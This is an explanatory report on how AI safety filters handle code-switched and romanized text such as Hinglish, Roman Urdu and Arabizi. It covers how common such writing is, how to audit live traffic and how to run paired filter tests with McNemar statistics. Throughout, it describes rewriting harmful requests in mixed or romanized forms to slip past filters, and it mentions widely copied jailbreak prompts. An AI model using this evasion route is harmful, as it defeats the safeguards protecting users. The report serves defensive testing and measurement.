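# Mixed-language and romanized prompts as a gap in AI safety filters: measuring it, explaining it and closing it

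## Mixed-language writing, romanized scripts and how safety filters read them

A safety filter is software that checks what a person types into an AI chat system, or what the system is about to send back, and blocks text it classifies as harmful. The system's replies come from a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it. Developers train most filters on English and a few other well-supported languages, usually in the script and spelling of printed text. Many people write differently. A student in Delhi may start a sentence in Hindi, finish it in English and type it all in Latin letters. A filter can miss a harmful request written this way even though it catches the same request in ordinary Hindi script.

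In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a request for seriously harmful help in Bangla, the language of Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. All six flagged it in Bangla script, but five called the same request safe when its wording mixed Bangla with another language. This is a single example picked as an illustration, and the average effect of mixing in the study was far smaller.

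### One sentence in several written forms

Take a harmless sentence about a meeting.

| Written form | Example |
|---|---|
| English | I have a meeting tomorrow morning. |
| Hindi, standard script (Devanagari) | कल सुबह मेरी एक बैठक है। |
| Hindi, romanized | kal subah meri ek baithak hai |
| Hindi and English, romanized | kal morning mein meri ek meeting hai |
| Hindi and English, each in its own script | कल morning में मेरी एक meeting है |

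The second row is a translation of the first, with the same meaning in different words. The third row is a transliteration of the second, with the same words written in different letters, so the two Hindi rows sound the same when read aloud. Transliteration into Latin letters is called romanization. The last two rows show code-switching, the use of two or more languages in one message or sentence.

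Linguists sometimes distinguish "code-switching" from "code-mixing". Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, use the first for changes of language between sentences and the second for changes within a sentence, but note that many writers treat the terms as synonyms. Here, "code-switching" covers both.

Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre (2026) insist in *Scripts Through Time*, a survey of transliteration in language technology, that romanization and code-switching are independent. The two often occur together and are easy to confuse. The table supports the distinction, since its third row has no English and its last row has no romanized Hindi. A filter might handle one and fail on the other, so a tester has to test them separately.

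Everyday names don't clearly separate mixing languages from changing script. Hinglish means Hindi mixed with English, mostly in Latin letters. Roman Urdu is Urdu in Latin letters, with or without English words. In the Roman Urdu benchmark from *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models* (Jamil and Rafi, 2026), the mixed version of one sentence keeps the English word "expectations", while the other version uses the Urdu "tawaqqaat". The two versions therefore differ in vocabulary as well as in the amount of English. For Bangla, *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) lists "Romanized Bangla", "Banglish" and "code-mixed Bangla-English" as separate forms. A Bangla speaker might type the sentence about the meeting as "kal shokale amar ekta meeting ache".

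Arabizi, the Arabic chat alphabet, adds digits to Latin letters. An Egyptian might write "3andi meeting bokra el sob7", where 3 and 7 stand for two Arabic consonants that English and French lack.

### Why people write this way, and why their spellings differ

People romanize partly because of keyboards. According to *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026), Arabizi arose because early phones handled Arabic script poorly. *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2020) reports that Latin-letter input was still more common in South Asia in 2020 than keyboards for Devanagari and related scripts. But keyboards can't fully explain romanization. Roark and colleagues point out that Urdu speakers also romanize widely, although Urdu's script is relatively easy to fit on a keyboard, and people still use Arabizi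 now that those early phones are gone.

Keleg and colleagues asked Arabic speakers about Arabizi, or romanized Arabic. They collected 189 responses in the summer of 2025, and 91 participants added comments. Faster typing came up in thirteen comments, not having to change keyboards when switching languages partway through in eleven, and Arabizi's suitability for informal texting in ten. A few people attributed their use of it to habit, and one theme in the tally includes feeling guilty about it. Eight comments mentioned people who cannot read Arabic script, such as some in the diaspora.

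The survey spread through social media and research mailing lists, so it leans towards students and researchers. Practice differed between countries: ten Egyptian respondents had stopped using Arabizi, compared with at most one in each of Algeria, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia. Better keyboards alone will probably not end its use.

Romanized and mixed-language writing is typical of private, informal conversation, such as text messages and WhatsApp chats. Jamil and Rafi add that people often use Roman Urdu when they write about personal distress. A filter meant to detect hints of suicidal thinking may therefore need to recognize them in informal wording that differs greatly from that of a newspaper or an encyclopedia.

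Mandarin has pinyin, a standard system for writing Chinese in Latin letters, but the South Asian languages have no such system in common use. People write down roughly what they hear, and they hear and transcribe differently. Roark and colleagues cite the comments under a single blog post, where the Hindi word for "corruption" appears as "bhrastachar", "bhrashtachar", "barashtachaar" and "bharastachar". They also asked native speakers to romanize thousands of words and then suggest other spellings. The speakers produced on average 4.2 spellings per word for Urdu, 3.8 for Bangla and 1.8 for Hindi. The ranking may partly reflect that some annotators offered more alternatives than others, but even the lowest figure means that one spelling per word is not enough.

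Spelling varies even more in romanized Arabic, or Arabizi. Keleg and colleagues report that earlier researchers found 69 spellings of the phrase "in sha' Allah" ("God willing") in one collection of Algerian comments. Arabic script usually leaves out short vowels, and Arabizi writers can include them or not, so "my love" may appear as "7abibi", "7bibi" or "7abebe". The variation follows patterns, though. In the Algerian comments, "ch" was about ten times as common as "sh" for the same sound, and consonants in general vary less than vowels. Spelling also reflects dialect, and speakers could often recognize the spelling of people from their own country.

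Romanization also loses information. In Arabizi, "matar" can mean "airport" or "rain", two words that are spelled differently in Arabic script. Jayakumar and colleagues explain that different words can end up with the same spelling, and that one word can be spelled several ways, a variation that makes it hard to convert the text back. A filter that has encountered a dangerous word in one romanized spelling may therefore fail to recognize it in another, especially since a change in spelling also changes the fragments into which a model splits the word.

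### What happens to a message in a chat system

Three parts of an AI system can stop a message written in Roman Urdu: the input filter, the language model itself and the output filter. Developers combine safeguards at several stages to limit the harm when one of them fails, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025).

The input filter comes first. It is often a guard model, a language model or smaller text encoder that developers train specifically to recognize harm. It gives the message a score, which the system compares with a threshold. Hassan and Hossain, for example, publish their full rule. Their classifier splits probability among three labels: unsafe, safe, and "safe-sensitive", which covers harmless questions on delicate subjects. If the unsafe probability reaches 0.43, the system refuses. Otherwise it computes an uncertainty score, one minus the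 highest of the three probabilities, and holds the message for review if that score reaches 0.45. All other messages go to the model.

In an invented example, a message that scores 0.40 for unsafe, 0.38 for safe and 0.22 for safe-sensitive falls below the first threshold. Its uncertainty is 0.60, however, so the system holds it back, which in these experiments meant a fixed refusal or a request for clarification. A message that scores 0.20 for unsafe, 0.70 for safe and 0.10 for safe-sensitive passes both checks, since its uncertainty is only 0.30. If that second message is harmful, the review rule misses it, because the rule only catches uncertain cases. An unfamiliar written form can lead to either uncertain scores or confident mistakes.

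A message that passes the input filter reaches the model, which has its own training in refusing harmful requests. The model may refuse, answer, or misunderstand the message and give a confused response that neither refuses nor helps. In testing, an automatic scorer can mistake a confused response for compliance. The output filter then reads the reply before the user does. If the reply is in Roman Urdu, this filter presumably has the same difficulty reading it as the input filter has with the user's message.

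Actual counts give a sense of how the work divides. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put a filter called Jev around a small language model and ran 970 English prompts through it, 720 with a harmful label and 250 harmless. In one configuration Jev blocked every prompt that scored 0.90 or more, let those below 0.30 through without further checks, and read the model's reply whenever the prompt fell in between. The results were as follows:

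| Where the prompt ended up | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Blocked by the input filter | 662 |
| Refused by the model | 15 |
| Blocked by the output filter | 13 |
| Answered | 280 |

The input filter made 662 of the 690 stops. Of the 280 answers, 240 went to harmless prompts and 40 to prompts labeled harmful. "Answered" means only that the user received a reply without a recognizable refusal. One of the researchers read 40 answers that the model had given to harmful prompts without any filter and found that six were safe. A model with firmer refusal training would shift the proportions, since this one answered 73% of the harmful prompts when no filter was used. But the example shows how much the outcome can depend on the input filter.

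A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful prompts that it labels safe, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it labels harmful. Suppose a tester gives a filter 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts in standard Hindi script, and it passes 5 of the harmful ones and blocks 3 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate is 10% and its false-positive rate is 6%. The tester then romanizes all 100 prompts, and the filter passes 20 of the harmful ones and again blocks 3 of the harmless ones. The false-positive rate stays at 6%, but the miss rate rises to 40%, which is 30 percentage points higher than in the standard script.

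Kabir and colleagues call the miss rate the "unsafe-as-safe rate". Jamil and Rafi report recall, the share of risky messages that a system catches, which is one minus the miss rate.

It also matters whether a figure describes the filter or the whole system. In a simpler configuration, where Jev checked only the input and blocked everything at 0.50 or above, Cognetti and Krishnamachari found that it let through 22 of the 720 harmful prompts (a miss rate of 3.1%) and blocked 24 of the 250 harmless ones (9.6%). The model then refused 5 of those 22, along with 3 harmless prompts that Jev had passed. The whole system therefore answered 17 harmful prompts and left 27 harmless ones unanswered. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts every unanswered harmless prompt as a false refusal, whichever component caused it, which is reasonable because the user doesn't care about the cause. But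 someone repairing a filter needs the filter's own figures.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The three-way configuration cut the number of unanswered harmless prompts from 27 to 10 but raised the number of answered harmful prompts from 17 to 40. A low miss rate on romanized text means little by itself, because a filter that blocked every message in Roman Urdu would have a miss rate of zero. Hassan and Hossain worry that a filter will treat unfamiliar writing as a sign of danger, and the main drawback of their own filter was that it refused harmless prompts in dialect or irregular spelling.

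### How the concern arose

Researchers first compared safety across languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four widely used models on a safety benchmark in ten languages and found more unsafe replies in other languages than in English. *The Language Barrier* (2024) studied low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, and found weaker safety behaviour and less relevant replies. It also found that additional safety training in a high-resource language reduced harmful replies, while the same training in a low-resource language brought little or no improvement. Later studies compared ways of writing a single language. Keleg and colleagues cite work on Arabizi and model safety from 2024, and by 2026 Jamil and Rafi had written 400 messages in English, in mixed Roman Urdu and in Roman Urdu without English, while Kabir and colleagues had put 10,245 Bangla prompts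 into three forms each. Unlike tests with translated prompts, the newer design can show whether a filter handles Bangla poorly in general or only fails to recognize it in Latin letters.

How much effort the gap deserves, and what kind, depends on three questions. How often do people use mixed-language or romanized text to attack a system, given that most people who write this way just want help with things like recipes or homework? Why do filters miss harmful requests written this way, when the meaning is the same and a bilingual reader sees it at once? Does training on mixed-language and romanized text close the gap? The disappointing result in *The Language Barrier* gives some reason to doubt that it does, but that result came from training chat models on translated text, and a filter has the narrower task of labeling messages.

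## How often users and attackers write this way

An operator can measure how common mixed-language and romanized text is as a share of all messages, of harmful attempts, or of harmful attempts that succeed. These shares can differ widely. For example, a service might receive 100,000 messages a day, including 1,000 attempts to get harmful help, and answer 10% of the harmful attempts in standard script and 40% of those in mixed or romanized text.

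| | Total | Mixed or romanized | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20% |
| Harmful attempts | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Successful attempts | 130 | 40 | 31% |

People who write in mixed-language or romanized text are less likely than others to ask this service for something harmful, yet their messages make up almost a third of the harmful requests that succeed. Researchers have measured what share of all messages is written this way for a few groups of users, but there appears to be no published figure for the share of harmful attempts or of successful ones.

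### The share of all messages

The best count of romanized messages comes from an Indian nonprofit that takes questions about pregnancy and newborn babies over WhatsApp. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, drew 3,153 messages from a pool of about 133,000 conversations. Apart from 321 messages in English, they found the following:

| Language | Standard script | Romanized | Romanized share |
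|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 158 | 702 | 82% |
| Telugu | 140 | 383 | 73% |
| Punjabi | 129 | 227 | 64% |
| Kannada | 253 | 210 | 45% |
| Nepali | 125 | 87 | 41% |
| Marathi | 253 | 165 | 39% |

Hindi, Marathi and Nepali all use Devanagari, but the romanized share for Hindi (82% by the paper's counts, although its text gives 83%) is about twice that for the other two. An operator therefore can't assume that a figure for one language applies to another with the same script.

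With English included, 56% of the sample was romanized. Khullar and colleagues apply that percentage to the 41 million people the nonprofit has reached and estimate that about 23 million users could face more errors. That estimate goes too far because they chose the sample to cover all the languages and a range of message lengths, so the 56% partly reflects how many messages they took from each language. The figures for single languages are more reliable, although they describe mothers and caregivers writing to a health service, who may write differently from people using a chatbot at work. There is little other evidence. *The Invisible Gap* (2026), a paper on how well models write romanized Indian languages, uses the same Hindi and Telugu percentages as its evidence from real messages.

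Some of the romanized messages contain English words. One mother used the English word "month" in a question about the eighth month of pregnancy ("8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye"). The table doesn't separate such messages from those entirely in Hindi.

There is less evidence on code-switching with chatbots. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) asked 42 students in Aruba and Curaçao to hold two five-minute conversations with a chatbot. Many people on these islands use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole every day. The students changed language between messages but rarely mixed languages within one. A filter that processes one message at a time would therefore receive most of these conversations as a series of single-language texts.

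The use of Spanish and the Creole also varied by topic, from 15% of messages in the conversation about university life to 24% in the one about local food and culture. Bush and colleagues cite earlier research in which people avoided languages they didn't expect a system to understand. A low rate may therefore partly reflect bad experiences with chatbots and could rise as models improve.

The number of people who speak several languages is a poor measure of how often people mix them in writing. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of bilingual and trilingual people at over 4.5 billion, but they may write most of their messages in just one language.

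### Why public chat logs don't settle it

Two large collections of real conversations seem the obvious place to count such prompts. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million from a website where visitors try out and compare models.

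Both teams used software to label the language. In WildChat, it labeled 53% of messages as English, 13% as Chinese and 12% as Russian. The shares for all languages add up to 100%, so each message counts towards only one language, even if it is half Hindi and half English. The labels also don't record script, so if the software recognizes romanized Hindi at all, it counts it together with Hindi in Devanagari.

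Better labels wouldn't solve the problem, because few of the people in question appear in the logs. Zhao and colleagues list nine locations for their users, none of them in South Asia or the Arab world. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, of which 76.3% were in English and one each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. If Hindi had matched its estimated 4.8% share of internet users, about 29 of the conversations would have been in Hindi. *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection from five platforms, is 61.8% English and 18.0% Japanese, with every other language below 3%. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) cautions that WildChat may not capture how different language communities use chatbots, because it relied on volunteers and free access. This weakness can carry over into filters, since some developers train them on these logs, as Kumar,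 Jain and colleagues did in *PolyGuard* (2025).

### The share of harmful attempts

Gupta and colleagues warn that malicious actors can use mixed-language prompts to get past safeguards. They cite researchers' tests, which show that this can work but don't measure how many attackers do it.

The chat logs contain real attempts. Zhao and colleagues found 9,845 uses of seven widely copied jailbreak prompts, which people paste in to get around a model's safeguards. They sorted these uses by the prompt's name, not by written form. The most frequent prompt appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, while the next appeared 2,337 times and came from 531 users. An operator counting romanized attempts should report both messages and users, because one persistent user can account for a large part of the total.

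Zheng and colleagues used a broader definition. They counted an attempt when OpenAI's moderation filter flagged something the user wrote, and a success when it flagged something the model wrote. For GPT-4 this gave 368 attempts and 109 successes in 7,304 conversations. But they found many potentially harmful conversations that the filter hadn't flagged, and warn that its recall may be low. If the filter can't detect harmful text in Roman Urdu, these counts leave out harmful requests and replies written in it.

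Adding a second filter helps only partly. The two that Zhao and colleagues used flagged 8.1% and 6.1% of users' messages. Together they flagged 10.5%, with only 3.7% flagged by both. A manual check suggested that most of the messages flagged by just one filter were toxic, so each filter caught toxic messages that the other missed. Both could still miss toxic messages in romanized text. The number of "toxic" messages is also a poor measure of how many people seek dangerous help, since the great majority of the messages flagged by OpenAI's filter were sexual.

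Later research on the logs can also leave out other languages. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of hostile users, kept only the 777,453 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M labelled as English, because its list of hostile expressions was in English. It also describes the conversations as sessions in which people probe and compare models, so an attack rate from this log may overstate the rate on an ordinary service.

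Collections of jailbreak prompts, red-teaming contests (in which participants try to make a system fail) and AI companies' misuse reports cover attacks more directly, but they are also selective. Collectors find the prompts that people share publicly, and companies can only report the misuse they detect. Contest participants respond to instructions and prizes. In *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), for example, the organizers encouraged participants to draw on their preferred conversational language.

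Benchmark success rates don't measure how often attackers write this way. In the imagined service, harmful attempts succeed 40% of the time when they are mixed or romanized and 10% of the time otherwise. Mixed or romanized attempts would make up about 4% of the successes if they were 1% of all harmful attempts, and 80% if they were half.

### Measuring how mixed a message is

An operator can count mixed-language and romanized messages because it has access to traffic that outside researchers lack. A program can easily tell Devanagari or Arabic letters from Latin ones by their character codes. Messages in Latin letters are harder to classify because they may be in English, another language that normally uses those letters, a romanized language or a mixture.

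A common measure of mixing is the Code-Mixing Index, which *IndicTalk* (2026), an artificially generated collection of conversations in nine Indian languages, credits to Das and Gambäck (2014). A person or a program labels each word with its language and leaves out anything that belongs to no language, such as a number. The index is then:

100 × (1 − words in the largest language / words that belong to any language)

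"Yaar, what's the scene" means roughly "Mate, what's going on?" It has one Hindi word and three English ones, so its index is 100 × (1 − 3/4) = 25. A message in one language scores 0, and an even split between two languages scores 50. The index depends on how each word is labeled. "Scene" is common in casual Hindi, and labeling it as Hindi would raise the index to 50. An operator should therefore decide in advance how to label borrowed words and how high the index must be for a message to count as mixed.

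The index can't find romanized text. *Challenges and Considerations with Code-Mixed NLP for Multilingual Societies* (2021) includes a sentence about having a fully autonomous vehicle in two versions:

| Version | Hindi words | English words | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamare paas fully autonomous vaahan hai | 4 | 2 | 33 |
| hamaare paas poori tarah se svaayatt vaahan hai | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The second version is entirely romanized Hindi, and it gets the same score as an English sentence. An operator who relied on the index alone would miss the romanized messages that contain no English.

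### Detecting romanized languages and correcting the count

Romanized text therefore needs its own detector, which recognizes languages such as Hindi or Urdu in Latin letters. A general language identifier may not be good enough. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) tested one, GlotLID, on 2,010 single-language reference samples covering 201 languages. It gave exactly the right language code for 81.4% of them and made no decision for 9.1%. Romanized chat messages are probably harder because their spelling varies and some words look English. For example, "main" is Hindi for "I", and "to" can mean "then".

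More specialized tools exist. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), a benchmark of romanized instructions, cites work by Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan (2023) on identifying 22 Indian languages in both their own scripts and Latin letters. For mixed text, Sheth and colleagues describe MaskLID, which needs no extra training and repeatedly looks for languages besides the dominant one.

Every detector makes mistakes, and an operator can correct the count for them. The correction needs the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of romanized messages that it finds, and its specificity, which is the share of other messages that it correctly leaves alone. The detector flags some messages rightly and others wrongly, so

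observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Say a detector flags 3% of messages as romanized, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. The true share is (0.03 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.79, or about 2.5%. Out of 100,000 messages, the detector flags 3,000, of which about 2,025 are romanized and 975 are false alarms. It also misses about 506 romanized messages. The flagged total is close to the true total only because the missed messages partly offset the false alarms.

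When few messages are romanized, specificity affects the estimate most. If specificity is 98% instead of 99%, the estimate falls from 2.5% to 1.3%. At 97% it falls to zero, since false alarms alone would explain all the flags, and below that the formula gives a negative number. But 99% and 98% are hard to tell apart in a small test. Among 200 messages that aren't romanized, we would expect two false alarms at 99% and four at 98%. That difference could easily be chance, so the operator needs to test a few thousand such messages.

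Those test messages should come from the operator's own traffic and be labeled by bilingual readers. Applying a correction based on all users to harmful messages alone is also risky, because attackers may choose different words or spellings, and the detector may find their messages more or less often than other users'.

### Counting what the filter missed

The log of blocked prompts is the easiest place to look for attackers, but it undercounts the kinds of prompt that the filter often misses. In the imagined service, the system blocks 810 of the 900 harmful attempts in standard script and 60 of the 100 in mixed or romanized text. Mixed or romanized text therefore makes up 7% of the blocked attempts (60 of 870), compared with 10% of all attempts and 31% of those that got through (40 of 130). If the filter missed every harmful message in Roman Urdu, the log would contain none, and an analyst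 might conclude that attackers don't use Roman Urdu.

Improving the filter can also mislead analysts. If it blocks 90 of the 100 mixed-language or romanized attempts instead of 60, the log of blocked prompts will contain 50% more of them, even though attackers haven't changed their behavior.

An operator who knows how often the system stops each form can correct the counts in the log. Dividing 60 by 0.6 and 810 by 0.9 gives the original 100 and 900. But the operator would need those rates for the requests that attackers actually send, and no correction can recover a form that never appears in the log.

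A random audit avoids the problem. The operator samples at random from all user messages, whatever the filter decided, and bilingual readers label each one for harm and written form without seeing the filter's verdict. They also read the replies to find the share of attempts that succeed, since a confused reply is not a success. Romanized text need not make the readers less reliable. When annotators for Khullar and colleagues independently judged the medical urgency of 200 messages, they agreed on 87.1% of those in Latin letters and 87.9% of those in standard script. Judging harm may be harder than judging urgency.

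The main obstacle is the number of messages to read. In the imagined service, only one message in 1,000 is both harmful and mixed or romanized, so a random sample of 4,000 would contain about four. The operator could instead draw 2,000 from the 20,000 messages that a detector marks as mixed or romanized and 2,000 from the other 80,000. If the detector is accurate, the first sample should contain about ten harmful messages. To correct for the uneven sampling, each message in the first sample counts for 10 and each in the second for 40. Romanized messages that the detector misses fall into the second group, where a reader can still find them. Ten is still a small count, and the true total could be anywhere from about 50 to 180 a day, so the operator would have to repeat the audit and pool the results before trusting a trend.

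## How to test a filter on the same request in several written forms

A paired test gives the filter the same requests in several written forms. If the verdict changes when only the form changes, the form is the likely cause. An audit of live traffic can count the harmful messages that got through, but it can't show whether their written form was the reason. People who write in Roman Urdu may ask about different subjects from people who write in Urdu script, and the filter may be worse at those subjects.

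The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones.
2. Write each request in every form.
3. Have native speakers check each version for meaning and naturalness.
4. Keep all versions of a request on the same side of the split between training and test data.
5. Run the filter on every version with the same settings.
6. Compare the verdicts request by request.

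### Choosing the requests

Public benchmarks offer ready-made harmful requests, but a tester should check their labels. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used MultiJail, a benchmark with 315 supposedly harmful prompts in each of ten languages. When they had a language model grade the prompts, it rated 45 as benign or mostly harmless. One came from someone who wanted to stop criminals from using their credit card. When a filter correctly lets such a prompt through, the test counts it as a miss.

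Developers may also have trained the filter on public benchmarks, in which case it will do better on those benchmarks than on real traffic. *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a Cohere Labs blog post by a volunteer team that tested a multilingual model, describes one way to avoid this. The team generated its prompts from recent news, which the model was less likely to have seen in training.

Each harmful request needs a harmless counterpart on the same subject, with similar vocabulary. A request for help with poisoning someone could be paired with a question about what to do when a child swallows detergent. Harmless prompts that are easy to classify reveal little about a filter. Most of those in Kabir and colleagues' test set are product complaints, which language models labeled correctly about 99% of the time in every form. Hassan and Hossain's test set includes harder ones, with 61 harmless questions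 on sensitive subjects alongside 89 plainly safe prompts and 204 unsafe ones.

### Writing the versions

It helps to change one thing at a time. For Hindi, this means writing each request in the same four forms as the earlier sentence about a meeting. Comparing the two unmixed versions shows the effect of romanization, and comparing the two that keep Devanagari shows the effect of mixing. People spell romanized words differently, so ideally two writers should romanize each request independently.

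Every written form has to be made from the same requests. Hassan and Hossain made most of their versions this way but took their dialect examples from a separate collection, so their dialect results don't come from a paired comparison. They also sensibly removed mixed versions in which substituting English words had changed nothing, because unchanged prompts would make the filter look more consistent than it is.

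People or programs can write the versions. Programs cost less than human writers and change the content in a controlled way. For example, Hassan and Hossain used fixed rules that replaced only nouns with English words, to preserve the sentence structure. But a program that converts text by rule tends to spell a word the same way every time, while real users vary their spelling. If the filter's developers used the same program to make training data, the test will partly measure how well the filter has learned that program's spelling.

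In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) tested how natural machine-made mixing is and how well models handle it. They built a dataset called CodeMixQA by having GPT-5.2 rewrite factual English questions as mixtures of English and twelve other languages, using four mixing methods for each question. Native speakers rated 100 questions per language from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced each version. Eleven models then answered the full set.

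| How GPT-5.2 mixed the languages | Naturalness | Accuracy of meaning | Models' answers (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping English grammar | 2.99 | 3.98 | 14.94 |
| Replacing words at random | 3.53 | 4.27 | 14.51 |
| Aiming for natural text, with no rule about grammar | 3.68 | 4.22 | 14.58 |
| Keeping the other language's grammar | 3.88 | 4.45 | 14.42 |

The models did best on the text that people found least natural, probably because sentences with English grammar stay closer to the original English questions, on which the models scored 16.89. A test made of such sentences could understate the difficulty of real mixed messages. But the difference between the top and bottom rows is only half a point. It holds for seven of the eleven models, while one tied and three did slightly better on the more natural text. The models were also answering trivia questions, so a filter's results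 might differ. The study is a good reason to check naturalness separately instead of inferring it from how hard the test is.

Human writers produce more realistic text, but they are slower and can unintentionally soften a request or change its meaning. A compromise is to have a machine write a draft and people correct it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025), GPT-5 romanized 2,000 Urdu idioms with example sentences, and three native speakers edited every entry until it looked like real Roman Urdu, including its informal spellings. They discarded entries they couldn't agree on. Editors may still leave a passable spelling they would never type themselves, so testers who use this method should also have people write a smaller set from scratch. If the filter misses a much larger share of the human-written requests, the results from the edited set are too optimistic.

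### Checking meaning and naturalness

Errors in the written versions of a request can look like failures of the filter. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of the MultiJail translations, and the raters found notable flaws or worse in 106 (11%), although the benchmark's creators had reported using native translators. One translation changed a phrase about stealing a car into one about warming it up, so a filter that passes it has not made a mistake.

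Translation errors had little effect on the overall results. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was in one language than in another. But bad translations were more common among the most extreme prompts, so a tester who examines the worst failures closely will find many that were badly translated.

Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for ratings by native speakers. *The Invisible Gap* describes a model that put a Russian word in the middle of a sentence that was supposed to be in romanized Telugu. The text got a similarity score of 0.81, but a native speaker gave it 3 out of 12. In another example, Telugu letters appeared in text that was supposed to be romanized Kannada. Its similarity score was 0.82, and a native speaker gave it 2 out of 12.

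The readers need to judge whether each version still asks for the same thing and whether someone would really type it. For the second judgment, "Would you send this to a friend?" is a better question than whether the text reads as if a native speaker had written it. Winata and colleagues asked the latter, and Hindi mixed with English scored slightly higher when the Hindi was in Devanagari, even though the annotator remarked that people mostly write such mixtures in Latin letters in casual messages. At least two people should read each version. Nine of the twelve languages in CodeMixQA had only one annotator, which makes it impossible to tell whether an odd rating reflects the sentence or the annotator's opinion.

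### Splitting the data and running the filter

A team that trains its own filter must keep all versions of a request together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the filter might learn a request in Devanagari and then recognize it in Latin letters from the names and numbers it contains. Kabir and colleagues also applied this rule to translations, rewordings and duplicates. The team also needs a third set of requests, a development set, for choosing the threshold. Hassan and Hossain used theirs to choose 0.43, and kept 0.35 as an alternative for operators who want to catch more and accept more false alarms.

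During the test, the filter should receive only what it would receive in use. Hassan and Hossain's classifier takes the written form as one of its inputs. A live system would have to infer the form from the message and would sometimes get it wrong, so a test that supplies the correct form could overstate how well the classifier would perform in use.

The tester should save the filter's scores as well as its verdicts, to try other thresholds later. If the output of a filter or chat model varies between runs, the tester should run each version of the request several times. Zhang and colleagues collected ten replies to every prompt. In a simulation beforehand, the single trait they wanted to measure accounted for 24% of the variation with one reply per prompt and 73% with ten.

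### Comparing the verdicts request by request

Imagine a filter that catches 340 of 400 harmful requests in standard script and 280 of the same requests when romanized. Its miss rate is 60/400, or 15%, in standard script and 120/400, or 30%, in romanized text. The paired results contain more detail:

| | Caught when romanized | Missed when romanized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in standard script | 260 | 80 | 340 |
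| Missed in standard script | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

The filter gave the same verdict on both versions of 300 requests, so only the other 100 help show which form is harder for it. If the form made no difference, we would expect about 50 of these to go from caught to missed and about 50 to go the other way. Instead, 80 went from caught to missed and 20 went from missed to caught.

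McNemar's test measures how surprising that imbalance is. With *b* for the number of requests that went from caught to missed and *c* for the number that went from missed to caught, the statistic is:

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (|80 − 20| − 1)² / 100 = 59² / 100 = 34.8

The −1 is a small correction for comparing whole-number counts with a smooth curve. If the form made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and would reach 34.8 less than once in 100 million tests. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the imbalance.

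The statistic doesn't give the size of the gap, which is 30% − 15% = 15 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for it, with *n* for the number of requests, is approximately:

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Here that gives 15 ± 4.7 points, so the gap for requests like these is probably between 10 and 20 points.

Bad conversions can also produce a gap that looks like a weakness in the filter. Suppose that 30 of the 80 newly missed requests lost their harmful meaning when they were romanized. Without them, the gap is (50 − 20)/370, or about 8 points. Reviewers have to check all 400 requests for such errors before seeing the filter's verdicts. If they checked only the 80 failures, they would remove bad conversions that count against the filter but keep those that count in its favor.

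Changes in both directions matter. Counting only the 80 new misses would put the gap at 20 points. *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt and Khosla, 2026) compared the labels that five language models gave to texts in Urdu script and to their English translations. The "missed-in-Urdu" rate, the share of texts that a model flagged in English but passed in Urdu, ranged from 2.4% to 9.9%. Labels changed far more often, for 15.9% to 31.6% of texts depending on the model. A missed-in-Urdu rate of 5% could therefore go with a large gap or with none, depending on how many texts the model flagged only in Urdu. These comparisons change both the language and the script, so they can't isolate the effect of either.

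A small test can easily fail to detect a large gap. With 40 requests instead of 400 and the same proportions, 8 would go from caught to missed and 2 the other way. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, a machine-learning paper with a short guide to the method, advises against the formula above when fewer than 20 items change. The alternative is to calculate the probability directly, as for coin tosses. A split of 8 to 2 or more lopsided, in either direction, happens by chance 10.9% of the time. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that this exact version is too cautious and that a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, works better. The mid-p version gives 6.5% here. Both results are above the usual 5% limit, even though the gap is still 15 points.

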